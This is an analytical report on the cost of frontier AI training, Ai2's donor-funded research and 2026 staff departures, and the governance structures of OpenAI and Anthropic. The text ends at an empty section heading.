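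## Whether donations can pay for advanced AI research

The $137 million in cash that donors gave OpenAI would now pay for little more than a quarter of one large training run. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4, a 2025 model that newer models have long since surpassed.

Epoch multiplied about 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips by a rent of roughly $2 an hour. It got the same total by adding up the costs of electricity and wear on purchased chips. Both methods use the same guess about how long the chips ran, so their agreement supports the hourly price but not the number of hours.

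### What a frontier model costs

Training costs rise quickly because companies add computing power much faster than it gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought only about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. Dividing one by the other gives

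5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4

This is close to Epoch's own estimate that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, if a leading run cost $490 million in 2025, leading runs would cost about $1.7 billion in 2026 and $6 billion in 2027.

Other estimates are lower. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that costs had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and they expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's later data up to July 2026. The most expensive run on that chart cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, so costs roughly doubled each year.

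But the chart leaves out any model whose cost nobody has estimated. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest, so the real record is probably higher. The largest figure in the database, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 3,000 times GPT-3's.

The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released.

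Companies now make nearly all the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, universities made one, and companies and universities made five together. Epoch's staff choose the models by hand, for reasons such as record performance or heavy citation, so the count doesn't include every model.

Ai2 made one of the 95. It has made 12 since 2014, while Anthropic, founded in 2021, has made 13. No other non-profit laboratory has tried for so long to build advanced models with a benefactor's money, so Ai2 is the best test of whether donations are enough.

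### Paul Allen's aim and the early projects

In a press release, Ai2 (2023) wrote that Allen created it "to drive high-impact AI research and engineering". On its website, Ai2 adds that the AI should address some of the world's biggest challenges. Peter Clark, who has worked there since the beginning, said in 2026 that Allen wanted to push science forward and benefit the world, and to do so in the open. Clark also said that Ai2 was meant to take a "longer-horizon view".

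All of these accounts date from after Allen's death in 2018, and only Clark's mentions a long horizon. The others could describe almost any worthwhile work on AI.

Aristo, which Clark led, is the project that best fits a long horizon. Allen had wanted a "digital Aristotle", a program that could learn science and answer questions about it. He had already paid for Project Halo, in which Cyc and two other systems took a chemistry test, but people had to write down the chemistry by hand. Aristo's researchers wanted a program that could get more of its knowledge from text, and they measured progress with school science exams.

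Ai2 took about five years to build a system, Aristo, that could do well on an eighth-grade science exam. In 2016, Ai2 ran a public contest on eighth-grade science questions, and the best of several hundred teams scored just under 60 percent. In 2019, Clark and his colleagues reported in "From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams" that Aristo had scored more than 90 percent on the eighth-grade exam, excluding questions that needed diagrams or written answers.

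Much of the late improvement came from language models that Google and Facebook had trained, which Ai2 had helped make possible. In 2018, its researchers and colleagues at the University of Washington released ELMo, which represented a word differently depending on the sentence around it, so "bank" had a different representation in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. Later that year, Google's BERT took the idea further with a different design and much more computing power. Ai2 then used BERT in Aristo.

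This is a good result for a charity. Donations paid for an influential idea and for a patient attempt at a hard problem, and companies paid for the expensive step in between. Aristo's scores jumped when the companies' models became available, which suggests that Ai2 could not have set the timetable on its own.

**Semantic Scholar** is a free search engine for research papers that Ai2 launched in 2015. It was useful almost immediately, so it wasn't long-horizon research, but it fits Allen's aim of helping science. Google already offered a free search engine for papers, but Ai2 also let other researchers download much of the underlying data.

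### The OLMo models

In 2024 Ai2 released the first OLMo language model along with its training data, code and evaluation tools. Many companies publish a model's weights, the parameters set during training, but few publish the rest. Of the 95 notable models in the AI Index, 80 were released without their training code and only four had open-source code.

Access to the training data lets outsiders investigate where a model's behaviour comes from. If a model solves a hard problem, a researcher who has only the weights can't easily tell whether it worked out the answer or had seen it during training. With Olmo, the researcher can search the training text. According to Ai2, outside researchers have used its open releases to find unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and reuse of human-written text.

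Olmo performs impressively for its size. The AI Index describes the results of Olmo 3.1 Think and Grok 4 on several benchmarks as comparable, although Olmo has about 32 billion parameters, nearly 90 times fewer than Grok 4. But its chart shows Olmo 3 scoring 78.1 percent on the 2025 AIME, a difficult school mathematics exam, and Grok 4 scoring 92.7 percent, so Olmo got about three times as many answers wrong.

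The Olmo models suit Allen's wish for openness very well, but they are a poor fit for long-term research. A language model goes out of date within months, so Ai2 has to keep releasing new ones if it wants researchers to study something current. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, praised Ai2 for releasing more than 100 models in one year. That pace is closer to a company's than to that of Ai2's work on Aristo, which was given five years.

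### $152 million from the government and Nvidia

In August 2025 Ai2 won its largest outside award, for a five-year project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). The US National Science Foundation (NSF) promised $75 million and Nvidia promised $77 million. Ai2 would build open models that handle several kinds of data and train them on scientific literature. Four universities would share the work. The first uses would include finding new materials and predicting what proteins do.

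NSF justified the award by pointing out that creating powerful models had become too expensive for university laboratories. It funded the award through a programme for research equipment that is too expensive for an ordinary grant but smaller than a national facility.

The award comes to about $30 million a year. If Ai2 spent all $152 million renting chips at $2 an hour, it would get 76 million chip-hours over five years, less than a third of what Epoch estimates xAI used for Grok 4. OMAI could make Ai2 a leader in open scientific models, but it is too small for Ai2 to match the companies. It also made Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, a bigger funder of Ai2's main project than any charity.

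### The departures of 2026

Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive since July 2023, announced on 12 March 2026 that he was leaving. Board chairman Bill Hilf told GeekWire that they had been discussing it for about six months. Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, and Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of donations.

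Farhadi went to Microsoft's Superintelligence team, which Suleyman had set up the previous November. Three colleagues went with him:

- Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo and was one of the lead researchers on OMAI
- Ranjay Krishna, who led Molmo, Ai2's models for images and text
- Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer

By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft. Ai2 called this "a small number of departures". Ten people are about 5 percent of its staff of roughly 200, but they included the core of the Olmo team, who knew best how to build Ai2's main product. In August, *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) described Farhadi as the leader of the Superintelligence team, with a long-term mission of making Microsoft self-sufficient in AI.

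Another explanation, besides Hilf's, is a change in Ai2's funding. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on Allen's instructions and opened publicly in August 2025. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing Ai2's overall annual budget with funding based on proposals from Ai2. They expected the fund to favour practical uses of AI over open general-purpose models, and said this helped to explain why model builders had left.

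A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its wider strategy. This is consistent with the report, since a funder can change which projects it pays for without changing a laboratory's mission. Hilf had also said that Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded, so nobody left because the money had run out.

Cost and the funder's preferences probably both mattered. Cost gives researchers who want to train the largest models a good reason to leave any non-profit. It is a weaker reason for a $3.1 billion fund to lose interest in models the size of Olmo, which are cheaper to train. If the reports are right, the fund chose based on what it wanted its money to achieve.

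A charity can defend choosing conservation software over another language model by arguing that the software will do more good. But the companies that dominate AI rarely publish their training data, so developing open models is also work that the market leaves undone.

### Ai2 from May to December

Clark, who had become interim chief executive, described his plans in an interview that Ai2 (2026) published on 1 May. He thought the speed of AI progress made longer-term work easy to overlook, and said Ai2's non-profit status let it study problems that needed sustained attention. He promised to continue with open models and research into how models behave. His other priorities were tools for scientists, robotics and the environment.

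If the new funding process works as reported, it will make long-term research harder, because ideas whose practical use is still uncertain are the hardest to justify in a proposal.

About a week after the interview, Ai2 announced that it had started using OMAI's computing cluster near Austin, Texas. According to GeekWire, the project had already contributed to a model for video understanding and to a more efficient design for language models. The cluster came into use roughly two months after Hajishirzi's move to Microsoft became public. Noah Smith, who leads OMAI, stayed, and the project kept its funding.

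Later news is consistent with both the turn to applied work and Clark's promises. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reported in November that Google was giving Ai2 about $5 million plus $1.8 million in cloud credits. Ai2 will turn one of Google's weather models into an open tool for projecting the climate 5 to 50 years ahead. The grant pays for a specified product, even though the projections are long-term.

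On 30 November, Ai2 released Olmicro, five language models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. It also published copies of the models from many points during training, so that researchers can watch an ability develop. The next day it released a research agent with 4 billion parameters, which Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes as fully open. These models are thousands of times cheaper to train than a frontier model, and some are more useful to scientists because anyone can repeat the experiment.

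So Ai2 kept building open models after losing most of the Olmo team's leaders. These releases are small, though, which makes it harder to judge whether Ai2 can still build competitive models at Olmo's former scale.

### What $3.1 billion can buy

At an endowment's typical spending rate of 5 percent, the Fund for Science and Technology could pay out

0.05 × $3.1 billion = $155 million a year

The fund's payout has to cover bioscience and the environment as well as AI. An equal split would give AI about $52 million. The next table is based on the more generous assumption that the entire payout goes to AI.

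| Expense | Cost | Years of the fund's whole payout |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's research computing, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 0.9 |
| Z.ai's research computing, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 1.4 |
| Training Grok 4 once | $490 million | 3.2 |
| OpenAI's research computing in 2024 | $5 billion | 32 |

Even then, the fund would have to save for more than three years to repeat the Grok 4 run, with nothing left for researchers or for the experiments they need to decide what to train. Companies' current spending would be even harder to match. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, although that includes the cost of serving its customers.

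The fund could also spend its capital. At 2025 prices, six training runs like Grok 4's would use up all $3.1 billion.

A much larger fund would not last much longer if it tried to stay at the frontier. Suppose it paid for one leading training run each year, starting at $490 million in 2025, and the cost grew 3.5-fold annually. The first three runs would cost $8.2 billion in total, so a $10 billion fund could not afford the fourth. A $100 billion fund could pay for four runs and most of the fifth.

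Costs can't grow at this rate forever, because even the companies would run out of money. If growth slowed to the doubling on Poleg's chart, $10 billion would pay for four runs and $100 billion for seven, which is still too few for a 20-year plan.

### Following a few months behind

The two Chinese companies in the table, MiniMax and Z.ai, are the best evidence against this pessimism. Each spent about as much on research computing as the fund could pay out in a year. Z.ai has since made the model that scores highest on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities among those with public weights. *Data Insights*, also from Epoch AI, puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models.

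A follower can save money because the leaders have already found out which ideas work. It should need fewer experiments, so its final training runs should take up a larger share of its computing budget. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in the companies' accounts. The share was about 23 percent at MiniMax, 12 percent at Z.ai and 10 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax fits the pattern, but Z.ai barely does, and Denain and Wu consider three uncertain estimates too few to settle whether followers save money this way.

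A well-funded non-profit might therefore stay fairly close to the frontier, but $155 million a year may not be enough. Z.ai's figure covers spending only up to mid-2025, well before its current model, and its spending has probably risen since. The figure also leaves out salaries and any chips the company owned.

Some followers also train their models on the outputs of the leaders' models, which a charity might prefer not to do. Anthropic said that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models to train its own models. A laboratory like Ai2, which publishes its training data, would find it hard to do this unnoticed.

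### Sorting research by the compute it needs

Most AI research doesn't need a frontier training run. The costs in this table are rough calculations, at a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

| Research | Compute for one experiment | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | Almost nothing | A laboratory with one modest grant |
| Studying and testing open models | Hundreds or thousands of dollars | A small laboratory |
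| Training small models | About $30,000 | A small laboratory, several times a year |
| Training a model the size of Olmo 3.1 | About $2 million | A large non-profit such as Ai2 |
| Training a frontier model | $490 million in 2025, and probably more now | Large companies and perhaps governments |

**Theoretical research** costs little beyond salaries. Ten researchers at $250,000 each, including office costs, would need $2.5 million a year, which a $50 million endowment could provide permanently. LawZero's mathematical work on Scientist AI is an example of this kind of research. Theories eventually need testing, though, and testing them on realistic systems may cost far more than developing them.

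**Interpretability**, the study of what happens inside a model, usually starts with a model that somebody else has trained. Predictions take only two of training's six operations per parameter, so running a billion tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model requires

2 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

At 10¹⁴ operations a second, one chip would take about 180 hours, which would cost around $360. Some methods are much more expensive because they train a second network to interpret the first one's internal activity, but they still cost far less than training the original model.

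**Evaluation** of open models is similarly cheap if the test is a list of questions, but more expensive if an agent has to work on each task for hours. The bigger limitation is that the most capable models are closed, so a laboratory needs their owners' permission to look inside them. With open models, it can study abilities that closed models had perhaps half a year earlier, if Epoch's result for cyber abilities holds for other abilities. That is recent enough for most questions about how models work, but it may be too late to warn of a new danger.

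Training costs vary widely with the size of the model and the amount of data. A model with 2.7 billion parameters, the size of the largest Olmicro, would need about 1.6 × 10²² operations to train on a trillion tokens. A modern chip that sustained 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take 15,000 hours and cost about $30,000. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion tokens would need 70 times as much compute, which would cost about $2.1 million. If the final run took up the same share of the budget as at the three companies, the whole project would need $9 million to $22 million of compute.

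Ai2 can afford that, particularly with the OMAI award. A non-profit can therefore afford everything in the table except the last row. Whether this is enough depends on the research question. Researchers can study how models learn arithmetic by training small ones, but they can only extrapolate from these to what a model 100 times larger will be able to do.

### Cheaper compute

A non-profit could wait for cheaper chips if its research question will stay the same, such as how a model like Grok 4 develops its abilities. If a dollar continues to buy 49 percent more performance each year, repeating the Grok 4 training run would cost about $30 million after seven years, which is what OMAI receives annually. Better training methods should shorten the wait.

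Waiting for cheaper chips does not help a non-profit that wants to study the newest models, because companies buy the same chips and use more of them. So far, compute per training run has grown more than three times as fast as chips have improved.

The price of using AI is falling much faster than the price of chips. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, measured on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. If a laboratory spends $10,000 on having AI agents write and check code for an experiment, then a year later equally good help might cost about $770. This saving could be worth more to a small non-profit than cheaper training, because small non-profits have few engineers and can't match company salaries.

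### Public clusters

A public cluster would let non-profits share chips that none of them could afford alone. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would cost about $175 million a year at $2 per chip-hour, slightly more than the fund's entire payout. It would provide nearly 88 million chip-hours a year. Repeating the Grok 4 run would occupy it for almost three years. It could instead give 1,000 researchers 88,000 chip-hours each per year, enough for each to run the $360 interpretability experiment almost 500 times.

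A government that wanted non-profits to train frontier models would have to spend far more than NSF contributed to OMAI. Epoch estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and building one takes about two years. NSF's contribution would cover 0.2 percent of the construction cost.

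## How rules and ownership are meant to protect a mission

Donations can't pay for frontier training runs, so a laboratory that wants to do them has to sell products, take investors' money, or both. OpenAI and Anthropic did both, and each adopted rules meant to stop the money from changing its purpose. Such rules work only if someone is willing and able to enforce them, and they offer little protection if the people they restrain can rewrite them.

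### The purpose clause

OpenAI's founding certificate commits it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. But the people a charity is meant to benefit usually can't sue if its directors ignore its purpose. In Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, the attorney general represents them. For OpenAI, they are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general can also act, because OpenAI holds charitable assets there. A charity's own directors can generally sue as well. To sue, donors usually have to show that they attached binding conditions to a gift, and Musk sued OpenAI partly on that ground.

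A charity's board can normally amend the clause that states its purpose, although money donated for the old purpose must generally still be used for it. The directors therefore write, interpret and carry out the charity's purpose, and in most cases only a state official can challenge them.

### A non-profit in control of a company

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI's non-profit ran its for-profit company directly. The company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any duty to make a profit, and warned investors that the company might never make one. The non-profit's directors could decide any business question, including whether to cancel a profitable product. State attorneys general oversee charities' directors, so they also had some indirect power over the company.

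OpenAI's non-profit also kept control of AGI. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology did not cover them. If OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, Microsoft would lose access.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft removed a protection that existed only in their contract, which they could change by agreement. Microsoft can now use OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that reach human level, and an independent panel must verify any declaration of AGI, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

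Under the new structure, the OpenAI Foundation holds special shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and also let it remove them. Other shareholders can remove directors too. This takes a two-thirds vote, and they can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, whose campaigners had opposed OpenAI's plans.

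For now, shareholders would find it difficult to remove a director if the Foundation objected. Removal takes two-thirds of the vote, and the Foundation owns 26 percent of the company. If the vote counts all ordinary shares, about nine-tenths of the shares held by others would have to support the removal. Microsoft owns 27 percent, so the removal would fail without its support. If new share sales reduced the Foundation's stake to 15 percent, about 78 percent of the other shares would be enough. Shareholders could then remove a director they considered too cautious, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

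The more serious weakness is that the Foundation and the company have nearly identical boards. OpenAI planned for every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, to sit on the company's board too, and for a second director to leave the company's board within a year. It said separate boards would lead to "fragmented governance". But separate boards are useful because they can disagree. Not For Private Gain points out that the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors means little if its own directors would have to dismiss themselves.

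### The profit cap

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. If a $10 million investment eventually became worth $5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the non-profit would receive the other $4 billion.

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, which was too high to matter in an ordinary success. An investor would need to earn about 26 percent a year to reach the cap in 20 years, and at 15 percent a year it would take 33 years. OpenAI said it expected to set lower caps for later investors, but it never published the details.

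OpenAI designed the cap for a future in which AGI made the company extremely rich, and most of that wealth would have gone to a charity. The recapitalisation replaced the cap with ordinary shares, which give the Foundation much more if OpenAI does fairly well but much less if it does extremely well.

The following table compares the two arrangements. It assumes that the non-profit had a 2 percent stake before the change, as Reuters reported in 2023, and that everyone else's caps totaled $2 trillion, a figure chosen only for illustration.

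| Total value eventually paid out | Non-profit's share with the cap | Non-profit's share at 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $40 billion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these assumptions, the non-profit would have been better off with the cap once the total passed about $2.7 trillion. According to Transformer, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the non-profit with more than half of the company, but outsiders can't check that without the old caps.

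The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 17 percent a year. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant could bring. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better. The warrant in effect sets a commercial deadline for a charity, though the deadline is 15 years long and the only penalty for missing it is losing the extra shares.

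The cap did little for long-term research. Investors were to be paid first, so the non-profit would have received returns above the cap only after the company had become enormously profitable. The cap could even have made investors less patient. Someone with ordinary shares may accept a delay if it makes the company more valuable, but an investor who expects to reach a fixed $1 billion limit gains nothing by reaching it later.

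### The promise to stop competing

In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" gets close to AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the specifics in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI would decide whether its rival met these conditions. If another laboratory had a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI's directors would still have to accept that estimate, agree that the rival shared their values, and conclude that it was ahead of them. If two laboratories each believed they were leading, neither would stop competing, even if both had made the same promise.

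OpenAI no longer sees this as a remote possibility. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Altman said in 2026 that he expected the company to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

The attorneys general required the new company to publish the charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this one of the key concessions. But Not For Private Gain notes that the promise is not in the company's founding certificate, where it would need to be to bind the company legally. The agreement with California cites the charter by its web address without attaching the text, which leaves some doubt about what would happen if OpenAI edited the page.

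Shareholders would also have a lot to lose if OpenAI stopped competing. The directors could ignore that loss if they treated the decision as a safety matter but would have to balance it against the mission if they treated the decision as business strategy, and the charter doesn't specify which it is.

### What OpenAI agreed to in October 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that its for-profit company run the business while the non-profit turned to healthcare, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected to the non-profit losing control of the company. Delaware's review took more than a year and included advice from an independent bank. Both offices agreed not to block the recapitalisation in return for commitments from OpenAI.

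The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) contains the following main rules:

| Rule | Who decides | When it applies | How it could weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | The Foundation's board | At any time | The Foundation could give up its special shares |
| The company needs written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create new shares that vote on directors | The Foundation's board | When the company proposes the change | The Foundation could agree |
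| Directors may consider only the mission | The company's board | On safety and security issues | The directors could define these issues narrowly |
| OpenAI must reduce a risk or halt a release | The Safety and Security Committee | When the committee thinks it necessary, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release | The Foundation could change the committee's authority after notifying the attorney general |
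| The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission | The company | At least once a year | The company could publish a vague report |

The rule on what directors may consider is stricter than ordinary Delaware law. If testing a model for another three months would cost $2 billion in sales, directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh that loss against the risk to the public, but OpenAI's directors may not count it as a loss to shareholders. They could still argue that OpenAI needs the revenue for its mission, perhaps to pay for safety research or to stay ahead of a less careful rival.

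The rule also covers only safety and security. Not For Private Gain regretted that it does not explicitly cover lobbying, where profit and the mission can also conflict. OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety or security issue, so the rule's scope is hard to judge.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and the company must sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can therefore act without persuading the company's board. Its chair, Kolter, can attend the board's meetings as an observer and receives the same information as the directors. OpenAI has not released the September 2024 resolution that sets out the committee's powers in full.

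If OpenAI breaks the agreement, California's attorney general can take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a cut to the Foundation's special rights. The attorney general cannot veto these steps but would have time to ask a judge to intervene. The office can hire experts to review such a transaction at the Foundation's expense, and it can meet OpenAI's senior executives every quarter. Neither side can end the agreement alone, but a future attorney general could agree with OpenAI to end it.

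Members of the public are not parties to the agreement, so they depend on the attorneys general to enforce it, but they can read the annual reports, which Delaware law doesn't require of PBCs. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not reply when reporters asked how it would keep the Foundation independent. Some critics remained doubtful. Not For Private Gain judged the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal but still a step down from the structure it replaced.

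### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic never had a parent charity. It has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who choose most of its directors. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Claim on profits |
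|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
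| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and the general vote elects three. The founders can therefore pick three directors but not a majority. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms but can stay indefinitely.

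The founders would keep their voting majority even if they owned little of the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. After that, the seven of them would own roughly 2 percent of the company and still control 50.1 percent of the general vote. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The special share expires once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date.

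#### The case for the trust

Anthropic's outside lawyers helped design a trust that would choose most of the company's board, and they described its purpose in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic's founders thought AI might soon become immensely powerful, and they wanted people with expertise in AI and ethics to make that choice.

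Anthropic's structure makes it hard for impatient shareholders to take over. Suppose an investment fund bought a tenth of the ordinary shares and demanded that the company cancel a slow research programme to raise this year's profit. Even if every other ordinary shareholder agreed, the fund would lose the vote. Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of the stock, but their shares carry no general vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) concludes that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns.

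Investors don't seem to have suffered from similar arrangements elsewhere. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on American technology companies that went public after 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This is weak evidence that the structure helps a company, because founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand extra votes.

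#### The case against it

Anthropic's trust can choose directors, but Popular AI reports that, according to the company's filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. OpenAI's directors must put the mission first on safety, while Anthropic's have only the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance the mission against other interests. OpenAI's rule is stricter, but its two boards have nearly the same members, whereas Anthropic has a separate group to choose directors.

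The founders may also be able to get around the trust. Anthropic said when it announced the trust in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If so, the trust offers more protection against outside investors than against Anthropic's own leaders.

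The founders have strong personal reasons to want a higher share price. Even after giving away 80 percent of their equity, each would keep shares worth about $4 billion at the $83 offer price.

Mowshowitz also calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". According to the filing, the trustees should have expertise in AI safety, among other fields. The four trustees at the time were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and a physicist. They may be good judges of directors but would probably need outside advice to judge whether a research programme on controlling AI was making progress.

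Anthropic may face more pressure from its bills than from its shareholders. It had committed to pay about $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, as part of roughly $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Directors with no interest in the share price would still have to find that money. Some suppliers' contracts also determine when Anthropic can draw on their financing, although Zinner notes that this doesn't show the suppliers have used these rights to pressure the company. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience. Anthropic's share structure helps with investors, but suppliers can insist on payment regardless of who controls the votes.

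### Owning the company outright

A non-profit that owns all of a company has no other shareholders to conflict with. The Mozilla Foundation, for example, owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox web browser. If the corporation gives up profit to protect users' privacy, no outside investor can complain. Any surplus it pays out goes to the Mozilla Foundation, whereas the OpenAI Foundation would receive only 26 cents of each dollar its company paid in dividends.

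Owning a company outright doesn't protect a non-profit's mission from the influence of the company's customers. Mozilla gets most of its revenue from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. The Mozilla Corporation also can't sell shares to raise money unless the Mozilla Foundation gives up part of its ownership, so this model would have been little help to OpenAI when it wanted billions of dollars for compute.

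Several Danish foundations have found a compromise between keeping control of a company and raising money from investors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns a little over a quarter of the drug company Novo Nordisk but holds about three-quarters of the votes. Investors supply capital, and the foundation spends its dividends largely on science. It helped pay for Gefion, an AI supercomputer that opened in Denmark in 2024. The foundation's stake is about the same size as the OpenAI Foundation's, but Novo Nordisk was already profitable and didn't need investors' money to keep up with competitors.

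There is some evidence that foundations are patient owners. In "Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners" (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues compared foundation-owned Danish companies with others. The foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Founders may be more likely to leave a stable company to a foundation, so ownership probably doesn't explain all the difference. Companies that borrow little are also very unlike the leading AI laboratories.

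### What the rules reserve for long-term research

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules mostly determine who controls the company, who gets the profits and who can stop a dangerous release. Either company could follow all of its rules and still do no long-term research.

In the earlier example, a laboratory's managers keep moving people from a 15-year safety project to a late product. The purpose clause would allow this, and a profit cap would make no difference. Anthropic's trust could replace directors who tolerated it, but only after noticing the problem, and it could not order the staff back. OpenAI's safety committee might intervene if it considered the transfers a safety issue. It could also refuse to approve the product until more safety work was done, but that would favour work that could be finished before the release over work that needs another ten years.

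One commitment in the California agreement requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, whatever staff, technology and other resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, and the company can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. In principle, the Foundation could use this to set up a long-term research group with access to OpenAI's best models. But the agreement sets no minimum amount, and the request would have to come from the Foundation's board, which is made up mostly of the company's own directors.

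The Foundation could also pay for such a group itself. By September 2026 its stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain. Selling 5 percent of that each year would raise about $10 billion annually, twice what Epoch estimates OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly that proportion, but the rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in its first year of large-scale giving, and has pledged $25 billion, without a timetable, for health and for making society more resilient to AI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the Foundation was "not a research organization".

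Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth around $70 billion at the offer price. That could support a great deal of research, but spending it on medicine or poverty relief would fit the fund's purpose equally well.

To protect long-term research, a rule would have to name an amount. For example, a company could promise to spend 2 percent of its research computing budget each year on projects it expects to take ten years or more. Based on OpenAI's estimated spending in 2024, that would have been $100 million. Managers would be tempted to relabel ordinary work as long-term, so someone outside the company would need to check the projects and be able to take a complaint to court. The rule would also need to cover staff, because a project can't use its computing budget if its researchers have all moved to the next product.

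## What happened when the protections were tested

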